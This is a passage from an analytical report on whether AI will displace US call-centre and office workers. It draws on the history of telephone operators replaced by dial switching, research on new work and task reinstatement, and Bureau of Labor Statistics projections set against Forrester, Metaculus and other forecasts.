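Both sources have weaknesses. The Philippine figures come from an association of employers that wants to attract clients and investment, and its leaders cite them as proof that AI does not displace workers. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status", without work but still formally employed, for up to six months. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call centre workers. If employers included such workers in their reported headcounts,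 the figures would show the job losses late or not at all. Revelio Labs builds its data largely from online professional profiles, which many call centre workers don't have or don't keep up to date, so its trend is probably more reliable than its exact level.

The global fall in headcount gives a rough estimate of the elasticity, but only with a guess about how much work AI has taken over. Suppose AI settled 15 percent of the world's contacts by mid-2026, at a tenth of the human cost. With no extra demand, headcount would have fallen by 15 percent instead of 5.3 percent, so contacts must have risen by about 11 percent. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 0.7. But call centres were growing long before language models, and if contacts would have grown by 3 percent a year anyway, the elasticity would be only about 0.2. A better estimate would need records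 of contact volumes and the prices clients pay.

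## How new work replaced lost work in the past

If cheaper service does not raise demand enough to keep clerks in their occupations, they will need other work. People who expect that work to appear usually point out that machines have eliminated large occupations before and employment has recovered. The closest precedent for customer service is the telephone operator. Operators handled calls all day, most were young women, and machines eventually took over almost all of their main task.

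### How the dial replaced the operator

In 1920 most Americans needed an operator to telephone a neighbour. The operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2 percent of working women in the United States were operators. Operator turnover was up to 40 percent a year, according to internal memos at AT&T, the company that dominated the network. That is similar to turnover at call centres today.

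The telephone network became harder to run by hand as it grew. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form nearly half a million. From the late 1910s, AT&T installed mechanical switches city by city. Subscribers got telephones with rotary dials, and turning the dial moved the switches to connect the call. AT&T still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which took more training and experience than connecting local calls.

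The changeover from telephone operators to mechanical switching took only a few minutes, but similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in *Answering the Call of Automation* to measure how the machines affected employment. They dated the switches from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, then matched the dates to complete census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

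"Answering the Call of Automation" compares the change in young women's employment in cities where AT&T replaced telephone operators with dial service with the change in cities of similar size where it had not. The main risk is that AT&T may have automated first where workers were scarce, which would make the adjustment look easier than it was. But a city's population predicted the switch to dial far better than anything else, and employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch.

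After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent at once. The study covers white, American-born women, who held about nine in ten of these jobs.

Much of this would have been hard to see in national totals. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The network was growing fast enough to offset the jobs lost in cities that had switched. By 1940, 60 percent of telephones had dials, but the number of operators had fallen only to 153,000. Meanwhile, the share of operators who were young, white, American-born women dropped from 69 to 28 percent. An occupation can keep most of its jobs while closing to beginners, and the recent payroll data on young customer service representatives could reflect the same pattern.

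### What the next young women did

Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. The table shows how the mix of jobs changed among those who worked. A figure of +0.8 means that the share of young working women in that job rose by 0.8 percentage points.

| Job | Ages 16 to 25 | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
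| Telephone operator | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work, made up for a third of the lost share, and lower-paid restaurant work made up for just over half. Teenagers did worse than women in their early twenties, who more often found office jobs.

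The evidence that employment fully recovered is imprecise. Operators fell by 0.66 percentage points as a share of all young women, working or not. The share of young women with any job rose by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The best estimate is that other jobs replaced all the lost ones, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes the possibility that they replaced none.

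### Where the replacement jobs came from

The productivity effect, in which automation lowers prices and customers spend the savings on other things, explains almost none of the recovery in employment. AT&T usually raised its rates after installing dials, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Customers had no savings to spend elsewhere, so the elasticity of demand hardly matters here.

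The young women also did not push other workers out, since their share of jobs in the occupations they moved into did not rise. Wages did not clearly fall, but the wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 percent up or down.

Feigenbaum and Gross instead favour the reinstatement effect. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed a typist, stenographer or secretary before. A doctor, for example, might have put a stenographer's existing skill to a new use, taking notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted such workers all along but had trouble competing with the telephone company for them.

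This explanation fits the secretaries well but is weaker for restaurants, where the researchers found no similar spread into new industries. Yet restaurants took in more of the young women than offices did.

The recovery also depended on the wider economy. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch. New work may be slow to appear when few businesses are hiring.

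### What happened to the operators themselves

Women who were already telephone operators did much worse than those who came after them. Most women changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched to automatic dialing, and with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

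Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to hold the same job a decade later. That effect looks small because most young operators would have left by then anyway. Among operators over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, the difference was 12 to 14 points. These older operators were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected.

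A government survey from the time followed 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

### Counting jobs that did not exist before

One occupation is a small sample, but *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured new work across the whole US economy from 1940 to 2018. The census asks people to write their occupation in their own words, and clerks match the answers to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When a title that isn't in the index keeps appearing, the clerks' managers decide whether to add it.

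The researchers compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. "Software applications developer" did not count as new because the index already listed "software developer". The remaining titles include mental-health counsellor (1970), conference planner (1990), fingernail technician (2000) and sommelier (2010). People did all of these jobs earlier, but too few for the Census Bureau to list them. New work in this sense is often an old activity that has become a specialism.

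Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles introduced since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

The 60 percent figure is probably too high. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that workers are spread evenly across titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) checked this method against people's written answers. The method estimates that about one worker in three does work introduced since 1970, but the answers put the share at 18.3 percent. Correcting the 60 percent figure for a similar error would reduce it to about a third. Older titles have had longer to attract workers, so the error is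 probably smaller for them, and the true figure may lie between a third and 60 percent.

Even a third is a lot of new work. But the bureau rarely deletes old job titles from its index, so the index cannot measure how much work disappeared over the same period.

### New clerical work has become scarcer

Between 1940 and 1980, many of the new job titles were in middle-paid production and clerical work. Since 1980, they have appeared mostly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, new jobs in health and personal services have largely replaced new jobs in offices and factories.

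The 2026 study finds the same shift in people's own answers. Among workers with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 percent of new work in the 1940s and less than 25 percent recently. When machines last replaced young women in a large telephone job, office work was expanding into new kinds of jobs. Office work has been a much weaker source of new work for over forty years, since long before language models.

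People with more education are more likely to do new work. From 2011 to 2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 were the most likely to do new work, and workers over 55 were the least likely.

New work pays slightly better than older work, by about 1.8 percent for otherwise similar workers. The premium is 4.7 percent for job titles added since 2000, 1.6 percent for those from the 1980s and 1990s, and roughly zero for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the premium reflects scarce expertise and fades as more people acquire it. But the newest jobs may simply be better, and people who take new jobs may be more capable in ways the census does not record.

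### Which inventions lead to new work

Automation does not seem to create new work in the occupations it affects. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. Patents that resembled the tasks workers did were classed as automation, and those that resembled what the occupation produced were classed as augmentation. A patent could count as both. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers. A 1999 patent for a way to repair fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers, because it gave them another service to sell.

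Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles and more jobs, while those with more automation patents gained no extra titles and lost jobs. The researchers found the same pattern when they used only the variation in patents that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because growing occupations attracted inventors.

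This is consistent with the telephone study, in which the new uses for workers that followed automation appeared in other occupations. Mechanical switching did not create new kinds of operator, and offices hired the young women for different work. AI will probably not replace customer service representatives' lost tasks with new ones in the same job, even if it leads to new work elsewhere.

Demand also affects how quickly new job titles appear. Chinese import competition slowed the creation of new titles in the occupations exposed to it, while changes in the age of the population sped up their creation in others. For this reason, medical secretaries, whose numbers have grown with health care, are in a better position than bank tellers.

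### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Job titles show where new work appeared, but not whether it made up for the work that machines took over. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimates both the new work and the lost work from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers.

When a machine takes over a task, income that used to pay wages goes to the machine's owner, and labour's share of income falls. When an industry adds a task that people do, the share rises. The share can also change when wages rise relative to the cost of machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo first estimate and remove that effect. They treat the remaining change as a shift in the mix of tasks between people and machines. They count a fall in the adjusted share over a five-year period as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

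Suppose an economy has two industries, insurance and hospitals, that pay equal amounts in wages. Over five years, labour's adjusted share falls by 5 percent in insurance, or 1 percent a year, and rises by 2.5 percent in hospitals, or 0.5 percent a year. Because each industry has half the weight, displacement is 0.5 percent a year and reinstatement is 0.25 percent a year.

Their results for the United States are as follows.

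| Yearly effect on demand for labour | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | −0.01% | −0.35% |

"Automation and New Tasks," a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimates how automation and new tasks affected demand for labor in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks raised demand almost exactly as much as automation reduced it. From 1987 to 2017, they offset only half of the reduction. The shortfall was 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over those thirty years.

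The number of Americans in work rose considerably after 1987, because the population grew and higher productivity raised demand for labour, so the 10 percent figure does not represent a fall in employment. The claim that new jobs always come combines the idea that total employment keeps growing with the idea that new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. The first was true in both periods, but the second stopped being true decades before ChatGPT. Anyone who relies on the second idea has to explain why the earlier period is a better guide to the future than the later one.

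The estimates assume that each industry either mainly automates tasks or mainly adds them in a given period. If insurers automated 3 percent of their work and added 2 percent in new tasks, the method would record 1 percent displacement and no reinstatement. The true rates of both are probably higher, although the net figure is unaffected. A more serious problem is that labour's share can also fall because large firms gain the power to charge higher prices, and the method would wrongly count that fall as automation.

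Autor and colleagues also found signs in patent data that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised demand any more than it did before. They caution that their measures are too coarse to settle the question.

### Why AI may break the pattern

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave nothing for workers to do is that when workers produce more, somebody has more money to spend, and spending creates work. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the belief in a fixed amount of work as the "theory of the Lump of Labour".

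Autor and colleagues point out that this reply is weaker than it looks, because the amount of work can grow without limit and still go to machines. They cite an extreme scenario described by Daniel Susskind in 2020, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. They regard new work as the main reason this has not happened, and the worry about AI is that it could take the new work too.

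A mechanical telephone switch could only connect calls, so it could not do the other jobs the young women found, such as taking notes in a doctor's office. A language model can answer calls, take notes and write letters, so it can also do part of many jobs a displaced clerk might turn to. The same applies to jobs that AI creates. For example, a company that needs someone to check its AI agent's answers can give much of the checking to a second AI.

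Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures imply that if AI had taken half of the new tasks that people gained after 1987, reinstatement would have been about 0.18 percent a year instead of 0.35. It would have offset only a quarter of displacement, even if displacement had not increased.

AI also affects many more jobs at once than automatic telephone switching did. About 2 percent of employed women were telephone operators in 1920, and dial service arrived one city at a time. Office and administrative support accounts for roughly one in nine US jobs, and all employers with an internet connection can buy the same AI at once.

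AI is also improving quickly. In little more than a year, voice agents went from failing most of Artificial Analysis' phone tasks to passing most of them. A young woman who became a typist in 1925 could expect decades before a machine threatened that job, but a clerk who retrains today has much less reason to assume that AI will remain unable to do the new job.

Two theoretical papers examine what would happen if AI could eventually do everything people can, which economists call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, from 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can keep rising forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall even before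 then if automation frees workers faster than investment creates work for them.

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from accessory work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work. People may keep some accessory work, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This result applies to the long run, when computing power is abundant, and does not predict what will happen to call centres by 2030.

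### Slow adoption

Skeptics of rapid change reply that employers take a long time to reorganise around a new machine. AT&T took about sixty years to convert its whole network to dial, finishing in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) reports that automating this one function, call switching, took nearly a century from the invention of mechanical switching. Call switching was tied to almost everything else the company did. Each exchange took two to three years to prepare and needed new equipment, telephones and directories.

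A company that installs an AI agent has some of the same trouble, because the agent has to work with the company's records, billing and refund rules. But the company doesn't have to put a new device in every customer's home, and it can buy much of the software ready-made, so sixty years is a poor guide to how long call centres will take to automate.

Slow adoption across a country can also hide sudden losses in particular places. Dial telephones took decades to reach everyone, but each city lost most of its young operators' jobs at once. Slower adoption does give new work more time to appear, but that does not change the outcome if AI can do the new work too.

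### Demand for human contact

Many new jobs have little to do with technology. In the 2026 study, about two-thirds of people in new work had job titles that the researchers did not link to technological change, such as drama therapist or conference planner. The researchers used a language model to sort the titles, and people who checked a sample agreed with 95 percent of its labels. Customers often pay for these services partly because a person provides them, so a machine that could do the same task might not be a substitute.

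This is probably the best reason to expect that some work will remain for people however capable AI becomes, but it is less reassuring about pay. New work that isn't linked to technology has a pay premium of only about 1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for new work that is, and much of the recent new work for people without degrees is in low-paid services. Customers' preference for people may also weaken, particularly among those who grow up talking to AI.

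### Bottleneck tasks

A task that AI can't do may become more valuable once AI does the rest of the work. Suppose an insurance claim takes three hours of paperwork and one hour of inspecting the damaged house. If AI does the paperwork, the inspection limits how many claims the insurer can settle, so a good inspector is worth more.

Each claim now takes one hour of human work instead of four, so the insurer must process four times as many claims to employ people for the same number of hours. Bottleneck tasks therefore protect the pay of the people who do them more reliably than they protect the number of jobs. They also give AI companies a strong reason to try to automate those tasks, which is how the bottlenecks disappear in Restrepo's model.

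### Work that nobody predicted

Forecasters can list the jobs that machines could replace more easily than the jobs that will follow. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Ten years later both wrote "Inventor, aeroplane", and by 1950 enough people designed aeroplanes for the Census Bureau to add a title for them. Nobody in 1900 could have forecast that job, so being unable to name the jobs of 2040 is not evidence that there will be few of them.

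The replacement of lost work in the past isn't evidence that many new jobs will appear, because it happened when only people could do most new tasks. Aeroplanes, for example, created work for designers because no machine could design an aeroplane.

### What each side has to assume

Optimists need people to keep a comparative advantage in enough of the new tasks, which is possible even if AI could do everything better. If computing power is scarce, companies will use it where it earns the most and hire people for the rest. But an employer who can choose freely between a person and a machine will not pay the person much more than the machine costs, and the best voice models already cost much less per hour than a US customer service representative earns. So scarce computing power may guarantee that people have work, but not that they earn a living wage. To expect decent jobs as well, optimists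 must assume that many new tasks will be ones that AI does badly or that customers want a person to do.

The pessimists' argument holds only if AI learns new tasks about as fast as they appear and does them cheaply and reliably enough that employers choose it. Current systems are cheap enough for many office tasks, and their reliability is getting closer to what employers need. How fast AI will learn new tasks is harder to judge, because a model may have few examples of a new kind of work. Employers would have little reason to train people for work that AI could learn within a year or two, but work that took AI ten or twenty years to learn could support whole careers, as secretarial work did for women who might once have been telephone operators.

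## Job losses and job creation compared year by year

New jobs make up for lost ones only if they appear at a similar rate, so the table converts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2025 to 2035 into average jobs gained or lost per year. The row for secretaries excludes legal, medical and executive secretaries. The Bureau classifies telemarketers under sales rather than office support.

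| Occupations | Change over the decade | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.5% | +592,000 |
| All except office and administrative support | +4.4% | +667,000 |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | −75,000 |
| General office clerks | −6.0% | −15,600 |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3% | −14,200 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | −6.0% | −11,400 |
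| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −5.6% | −8,600 |
| Data entry keyers | −25.5% | −3,400 |
| Telemarketers | −21.4% | −1,300 |

If these projections are right, the rest of the economy will add almost nine jobs for every office job that disappears. AI accounts for only part of the office losses. According to TechInformed, the bureau expects automated phone systems to eliminate switchboard jobs and other workers to take over some of the typists' work.

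However, the projected office losses look too small. The previous year's edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* projected that office support would lose 761,900 jobs between 2024 and 2034. The bureau's employer survey then showed a loss of about 465,000 in the first year, 61 percent of the ten-year total. The new edition starts from that lower employment level and projects almost the same decline again.

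### Where the bureau expects growth

Private health care and social assistance should add 2.2 million jobs by 2035, or 37 percent of all new jobs, because the population is ageing and chronic illness is becoming more common. Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 new jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is more than the whole office group is expected to lose. The aides earned a median of $34,900 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most new jobs* (2025), while the median for office and administrative support was $47,450 in 2025.

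The next largest gains are in professional, scientific and technical services (926,700 jobs), hotels and restaurants (607,400) and construction (410,700), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and social assistance most new jobs* (2026). The bureau attributes part of the growth in professional services to demand for AI systems and advice about them.

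Most of this growth has little to do with automation. Older people would need care even if every clerk kept her job, so the new care jobs are not evidence that cheaper office work creates employment elsewhere. Displaced clerks could still take these jobs. Because the working-age population will grow slowly, health care employers may have trouble filling them unless workers leave other occupations.

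### Why the projected total cannot settle the question

The bureau estimates how many people will want to work before it estimates how many jobs there will be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a formula for potential labour input. Leaving out hours worked, it is

workers employed = adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. With 280 million adults, a participation rate of 62 percent and unemployment of 4 percent, about 167 million people would have jobs. The bureau assumes an unemployment rate that it considers normal for a healthy economy. It then projects each industry and occupation separately and adjusts the results to fit the total.

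If the bureau's staff decided that AI would remove another two million office jobs but left the population, participation and unemployment figures unchanged, total projected employment would stay the same, so other occupations would have to gain two million jobs. The bureau also states that if AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, its projections would show higher output but the same employment.

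The bureau uses this method because it wants to show long-term changes in the mix of jobs, which a recession in the final year would hide. The projections are useful to a student choosing between nursing and bookkeeping, who needs to know which occupation is growing. They cannot be used to test whether there will be enough jobs for everyone, because the bureau assumes that there will be.

Even "full employment" in this sense allows for some people whose skills no employer wants. The bureau calls this structural unemployment and counts it as part of the normal rate. If AI left many clerks unable to find work for years, the normal rate would rise and the bureau would have to lower its total, but it has no data to estimate by how much.

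### The break-even rate

The projections can still show how fast office jobs would have to disappear to cancel the growth elsewhere. If 752,100 jobs are 4.0 percent of the office group, the group had about 18.8 million jobs in 2025, give or take 240,000 for rounding. The yearly loss that would stop total employment from growing is

667,000 ÷ 18.8 million = 3.5 percent

After ten years at that pace, the office group would have lost 6.7 million jobs, more than a third of its total. As the group shrank, the annual loss of 667,000 jobs would be a larger share of it each year. A constant decline of 4.3 percent a year would produce the same ten-year loss.

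Unemployment could start to rise long before office losses reached the break-even rate. The bureau expects 5.9 million more jobs because it expects roughly that many more workers. If employment did not grow, the economy would be 5.9 million jobs short by 2035, about 3.4 percent of the projected total. Some people without jobs would be counted as unemployed, and others would stop looking. Avoiding that shortfall would require extra jobs elsewhere to offset any office losses above the projected 75,000 a year.

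But the economy can probably create far more than 667,000 other jobs a year. Total US employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, or about 1.7 million jobs a year. An ageing population explains part of the projected slowdown, and Axios adds that other reports cite the recent drop in immigration. Both mainly limit the number of workers, so if displaced clerks were looking for work, employers might hire more people than the bureau projects.

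Recent experience gives this argument some support. In the year to May 2025, office support lost 2.6 percent of its jobs, or about 465,000. That was 70 percent of the break-even figure, and gains elsewhere still raised total employment by 0.8 percent. One year is a short test, though, and AI agents were much less capable then.

Office employment could also fall at the break-even rate without any layoffs if employers left about two in five job openings unfilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in office and administrative support, all to replace people who permanently leave their occupations.

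### Forecasts for customer service

In *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, the research firm Forrester predicts much faster losses, with AI eliminating 49 percent of current customer service jobs by 2030. Applied to the 2.67 million representatives in the United States, that is 1.3 million jobs, or about 327,000 a year over the four years from 2026. The workforce would shrink by roughly 15 percent a year, which is well below the normal staff turnover of a call centre but somewhat above the roughly 11 percent of representatives who leave the occupation each year.

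Forrester's figure is 23 times the bureau's yearly loss for the occupation, but only half the break-even figure. If all other office jobs followed the official projection, total employment would still grow by about 279,000 a year. The extra losses would total 1.25 million jobs over four years. If none of those workers found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

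If AI instead eliminated 49 percent of all office and administrative jobs over the same four years, the group would lose 2.3 million jobs a year, about three and a half times the break-even figure. The effect on total employment therefore depends more on whether secretaries, bookkeepers and general clerks lose jobs at a similar rate than on whether Forrester is right about call centres.

Forrester's forecast depends on assumptions about staffing ratios and containment rates (the share of contacts that AI handles without a person). Forrester advises companies to model rising containment while holding the number of contacts steady. If it did the same in its own forecast, it assumed that demand would not grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, mostly projects past trends forward.

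According to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, many contact centres will not reach the projected rates of automation. Some handle regulated work or work where mistakes are expensive, and others lack the written knowledge or the connections to company records that an AI agent needs. Forrester also warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place", so a forecast of exactly 49 percent seems too precise.

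The forecast covers only current jobs that disappear, so new jobs in the same departments could offset some of the loss. Customer Experience Dive reports that Forrester expects the largest cuts in retail and administrative support services, where representatives need less expertise.

High automation rates do not show how many people an organisation employs, though some coverage treats them as proof that jobs are already disappearing. Nicastro, in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, reports that AI resolves 90 percent of inquiries for travellers at Heathrow Airport and is involved in 96 percent of customer inquiries at Anthropic. But a person may still settle an inquiry that involves AI, and a company can automate most of its contacts while its customer base grows.

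Sam Altman went further than Forrester. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in July 2025 he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that some categories of jobs would be "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as the clearest example. He gave no date, so the prediction is hard to compare with yearly figures. If all 2.67 million US customer service jobs disappeared over ten years, the loss would be 267,000 a year, well below the break-even figure. Over four years, it would be 667,000 a year, which would cancel all the growth the bureau expects outside office work. By May 2026 Altman was "delighted to be wrong" about the speed and extent of job losses from AI.

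Sellers reports that the research firm Cavell expects the number of contact centre agents worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, an average of 375,000 more jobs a year. Cavell also estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created over the period, so without it the number of agents would reach 18.7 million, growing about 5 percent a year.

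Cavell therefore agrees that AI will remove a lot of work but disagrees about demand. Its forecast looks optimistic, because Revelio Labs' figures show global call centre employment falling by about 2 percent a year since December 2023. For the forecast to be right, that trend would have to reverse almost at once. Even if it did, all the growth could be outside the United States.

Cost is another point of disagreement. Gartner predicts that by 2030 resolving a customer's request with AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many companies now pay for an offshore worker to handle a consumer's request. An AI resolution currently costs roughly $0.99 to $1.50. Because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling steeply, Gartner's prediction can come true only if each resolution uses far more computing or vendors raise their prices a lot. Both are possible, because harder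 requests take more steps and vendors may now be charging less than their costs.

A price of $3 would protect offshore jobs much more than American ones, because AI would still be far cheaper than a representative in the United States.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He described a possible future in which the economy grows rapidly but "20% of people don't have jobs".

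If unemployment started at about 4 percent in a workforce of 170 million, another 10 to 27 million people would have to become unemployed to reach that range. Over five years, that is 2 to 5.4 million a year, three to eight times the break-even figure. There are fewer than 27 million office and administrative jobs in the country. For Amodei's worst case to happen, AI would have to eliminate jobs in many other fields too, such as law and finance, and the rest of the economy would have to absorb very few of the people who lost them. The bureau assumes that AI will not eliminate jobs that widely and that the economy will absorb many of the people who lose them.

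Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expect an outcome between Amodei's warning and the official projection. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines the predictions of several dozen people. On December 5, 2026, the median forecast put US employment 0.9 percent below its 2025 level in 2030 and 2.2 percent below it in 2035. Based on the bureau's job count, that is a loss of about 320,000 jobs a year up to 2030 and 440,000 a year from 2030 to 2035, whereas the bureau projects a gain of 592,000 a year.

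The forecasters are very unsure, giving a one-in-four chance that employment will fall by more than 11.3 percent by 2035 and the same chance that it will grow by more than 4.5 percent. The bureau's projection of 3.5 percent growth is between those figures but near the top, so they consider it optimistic but quite possible.

Further progress in AI explains only about half of the gap between Metaculus's main forecast and the bureau's projection. Metaculus also asked what would happen if AI systems stopped improving on benchmarks, and the median forecast for 2035 was growth of 0.7 percent. This is 2.9 percentage points above the main forecast but 2.8 points below the bureau's projection. The forecasters may expect companies to cut jobs as they adopt existing AI, or they may expect less immigration or a weaker economy.

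One Metaculus forecaster expects new jobs, higher demand and tasks that still need a person to limit job losses until 2030, but expects AI to have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh all three. Metaculus forecasters also expect the average working week to be about two hours shorter by 2035, so total paid hours would fall by a larger percentage than the number of jobs.

Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that in the first round, forecasters expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 percent by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent. Metaculus doesn't ask about clerks or customer service representatives, but if the office group shrank by 17.2 percent, it would lose about 323,000 jobs a year, less than half of the break-even figure. Office losses of that size could not reduce total employment by themselves, so the forecast also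 depends on losses in other exposed work, such as software development, or on weaker growth elsewhere.

Economists seem less worried about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. According to the paper's abstract, they also expected only small falls in labour force participation, of the size that ageing alone would produce. Their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in a typical official forecast. They agree with the bureau about work but expect AI to raise output more.

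The economists' long-term forecasts vary more with the speed of AI progress. Human Resources Director reports that labour force participation in 2050 would be 59.2 percent if progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. Ageing probably causes most of the fall in the slow scenario, which leaves the 4.2-point difference between the scenarios as the effect of AI. In a population of 275 million adults, that is about 11.6 million people, or 460,000 a year over 25 years. The low end of the economists' range for the rapid scenario is 45.5 percent, which would mean about 1.5 million people a year. These figures count unemployed people who are still looking for work as part of the labour force, so the number without jobs could be higher.

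For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers and projected that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. AI and information processing account for 11 million of the gains and 9 million of the losses, or about 2.2 million and 1.8 million a year. Employers expect clerical and secretarial jobs to be among the fastest to decline.

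The Forum doesn't assume full employment, but it relies on employers to predict their own hiring several years ahead, which they are not very good at. In Gartner's surveys, most customer service organisations expected to cut representatives, but a year later only about a fifth had done so because of AI. Employers also cannot report the plans of companies that don't exist yet. Those companies may create many of the new jobs, or they may be much smaller than the firms they replace.

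### Jobs created by AI itself

The bureau expects several industries to grow partly because of AI. The table shows their projected job gains as yearly averages, to compare with the 75,000 office jobs the bureau expects to disappear each year.

| Industry | Jobs added per year, 2025–35 | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure and data processing | 12,000 | AI adoption supports the growth |
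| Utilities | 5,900 | AI is one source of demand for electricity |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 92,700 | Includes AI research, systems and consulting |
| Construction | 41,100 | Includes data centres, among many other projects |

The industries in the first two rows would together add about a quarter as many jobs as office work is projected to lose. Whether AI creates enough jobs to offset the office losses therefore depends mostly on professional services. Even if AI caused all the growth in the first two industries, it would also have to account for 62 percent of the growth in professional services to match the officially projected office losses. That seems unlikely, since the industry also includes lawyers, accountants and engineers, whose work has other sources of demand. If Forrester were right about customer service, AI-created jobs would cover a much smaller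 share of the losses.

Some of the new jobs pay far more than clerical work. Data scientists earned a median of $120,230 in 2025, two and a half times the median for office support, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations*. The bureau expects 95,400 more data scientists by 2035, or about 9,500 a year. Many will work in the industries in the table, so adding them to its totals would count some jobs twice.

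Data centre construction is harder to compare with clerical work because the jobs are temporary. Even if every new construction job in the projection were at a data centre, that would add only 41,100 jobs a year. But the projection compares only 2025 with 2035, so it would miss a boom that began and ended between those years, and the number of builders at the peak could be much higher.

Suppose a data centre needs 1,500 builders for two years and then employs 100 people to run it. The construction provides 3,000 person-years of work, as much as 100 clerical jobs that last 30 years each. The builders can then move to another site only if companies keep starting new ones. The number of construction jobs therefore falls when the pace of building slows, even if the existing data centres stay open.

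People who train AI systems by labelling examples or grading answers are the hardest to count. US occupational statistics have no separate category for them, and many are freelancers, whom the employer survey doesn't cover. The number of people registered on an annotation platform can also greatly overstate employment. If 100,000 people have accounts and work an average of five hours a week, their work equals that of 12,500 full-time employees. These jobs are probably less secure than the clerical jobs they are supposed to replace, because the work often comes in short projects and AI systems can increasingly grade each other's answers.

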